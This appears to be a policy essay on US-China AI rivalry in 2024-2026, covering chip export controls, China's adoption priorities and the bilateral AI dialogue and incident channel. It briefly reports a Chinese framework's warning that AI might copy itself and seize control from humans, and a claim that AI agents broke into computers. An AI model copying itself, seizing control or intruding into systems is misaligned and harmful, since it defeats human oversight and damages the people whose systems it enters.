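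China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Some of that was stockpiling by factories that expected further bans. Since 2022, US export controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

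China still does not make enough chips to meet the increased demand. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, but Nvidia was thought to have sold China about a million of its H20 chips in 2024. Huawei also relied partly on foreign factories. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies that reached Huawei through intermediaries.

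Export controls can slow a country at first but help it later. In an invented example, China without controls imports 1,000 units of computing power a year and initially makes 100, with its own output growing by 30 per cent a year. With controls, it imports only 300 units a year, but its own output grows by 80 per cent a year.

| Units obtained in | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
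| Year 1 | 1,130 | 480 |
| Year 2 | 1,169 | 624 |
| Year 3 | 1,220 | 883 |
| Year 4 | 1,286 | 1,350 |

From year 4, China gets more each year than it would have without the controls, and from year 6 its total since they began is also larger. If the controls raise growth to only 50 per cent, China does not get more in any year until year 7. People who expect AI to become decisive within three years should therefore care mostly about the early loss, while those who expect a competition lasting decades should care more about the later gain.

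American policy in 2026 tried to keep China dependent without letting it catch up. Washington licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a good chip but no longer the best, and Trump suggested selling China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they too were out of date. China bought few H200s. Bessent, the treasury secretary, attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent had an interest in making the controls look successful, but Beijing had been pushing buyers towards Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones.

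China's refusal to buy suggests that Beijing would accept slower progress now in return for being harder to coerce later, since the refusal is hard to explain if its only aim is to have the best model as soon as possible. If so, China is reacting more to American controls than to the American lead.

China has also retaliated against American export controls by restricting its own exports. In December 2024, one day after the United States tightened its controls, China banned exports to America of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for exports of rare earths used in making advanced chips and in AI research with military uses, then suspended the rules as part of a trade truce. These restrictions could have slowed American AI without any sabotage, but China used them to bargain over trade and technology controls and gave them up for concessions,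 rather than sustaining them to stop the leader.

### One race or several

Many American analysts think China is racing for the most capable systems and trails because it lacks chips. China's 2017 national plan set a date for world leadership in AI, Alibaba says it wants superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. The Chinese government pressed companies to catch up and praised them when they did. On this view, Chinese developers make efficient models because they have to, and would train much larger ones if they had enough chips.

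Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress" because of the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. The main candidates for these axes are efficiency, open models and adoption. There is evidence of adoption in China's factories, which installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That was more than half of the world's total and almost nine times as many as American factories installed. Chinese firms are also moving quickly into driverless taxis and autonomous drones.

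A company that cannot get enough chips to serve customers worldwide can release open models that they run on their own computers. The company gains users and reputation, and its government gains influence. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

The two readings are closer than their slogans suggest, since in both, constraints shape what Chinese developers do. The difference is over what China would do with enough chips. The other races are substitutes for the one China cannot win if it would put the chips into ever larger training runs, but goals in their own right if it would use most of them to spread AI through the economy.

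China's companies and its government have probably responded differently. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot openly compete for the frontier. The government has set firm targets for adoption and for independence from foreign suppliers, but none for building AGI first. Its low demand for American chips suggests that it is sincere about these targets. Its priorities could change quickly if the leadership decided that AGI was close and would give its owner lasting power, because the companies already have the researchers and ambition that a national project would need.

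### What Chinese leaders say about AGI and its risks

Chinese leaders rarely describe AI as a race with a single finish line. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that China must face up to its gaps, rely on itself and direct AI towards practical applications. He also said that AI brought both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. In private, he and his colleagues appear more worried about falling behind. The Wall Street Journal reports that leaders in Beijing believe losing ground in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. That belief would give them reason to fear coming second, though less than if they expected a rival to disarm China.

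The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The warning is striking for an official document, but it is brief, and most Chinese rules still deal with content, data and social order.

State security officials worry more about what other people will do with AI. In an article published on 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use it to threaten China's political system, for instance by spreading fake videos. ABC News reports that he named Claude and GPT as tools that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons. He also warned of data leaks and problems for government. In Chen's view, people might use the strongest American models against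 China, which is a reason to want equally good models or better defences.

### The response to calls for pacing

Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei called for pacing, so it was probably not a reply. Chinese leaders continued to say that China should develop AI faster and become self-reliant, while controlling the risks and helping to build global rules.

When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A trailing state would naturally ask for restraint, because any limit that slows the leader helps it catch up. Xi may also have meant what he said, since a disaster caused by an American company could harm China. By Jervis's test, proposing limits that both sides could verify would be better evidence of Xi's motives than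 a general appeal.

On the American side, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the United States will not slow down, China cannot show how it would respond. Amodei's claim that China would not follow an American pause, and Lifland's hope that it might, both remained untested.

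### The AI dialogue

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the talks then lapsed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round. They signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that talks would still help Washington by revealing something about China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing could presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

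The first exchange took place in September, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. They also run the trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of trade consultations. This gives the talks powerful sponsors, but also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

After Xi's visit that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement, neither of which limits what either country may build. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November". China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised another exchange in November.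 Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new name, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely use would be to warn the other country that an AI agent had broken into its computers. OpenAI's agents had shown over the summer that this could happen. Without a warning, the victim might mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Triolo notes that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

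More ambitious agreements are difficult because neither side wants to lock in the current balance. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former American official who helped design the chip controls, made this point at the Council on Foreign Relations. He thought the modest results of September might already be near the limit of what the relationship could support.

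In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, which would go further than reporting accidents. Gilad Abiri likewise argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls again. The new rule requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from renting them there. American companies are exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump,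 calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Beijing evidently wanted to keep talking while it objected to the controls.

Bessent said after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, a broader commitment than the nuclear understanding of 2024. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, so it is unclear exactly what China accepted. Bessent added that the agreement would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

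The two governments scheduled the next exchange for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether it took place or what it achieved. Even a successful meeting on the agenda Bessent described would have produced shared testing methods and a working alarm, but left both countries free to build as fast as they could.
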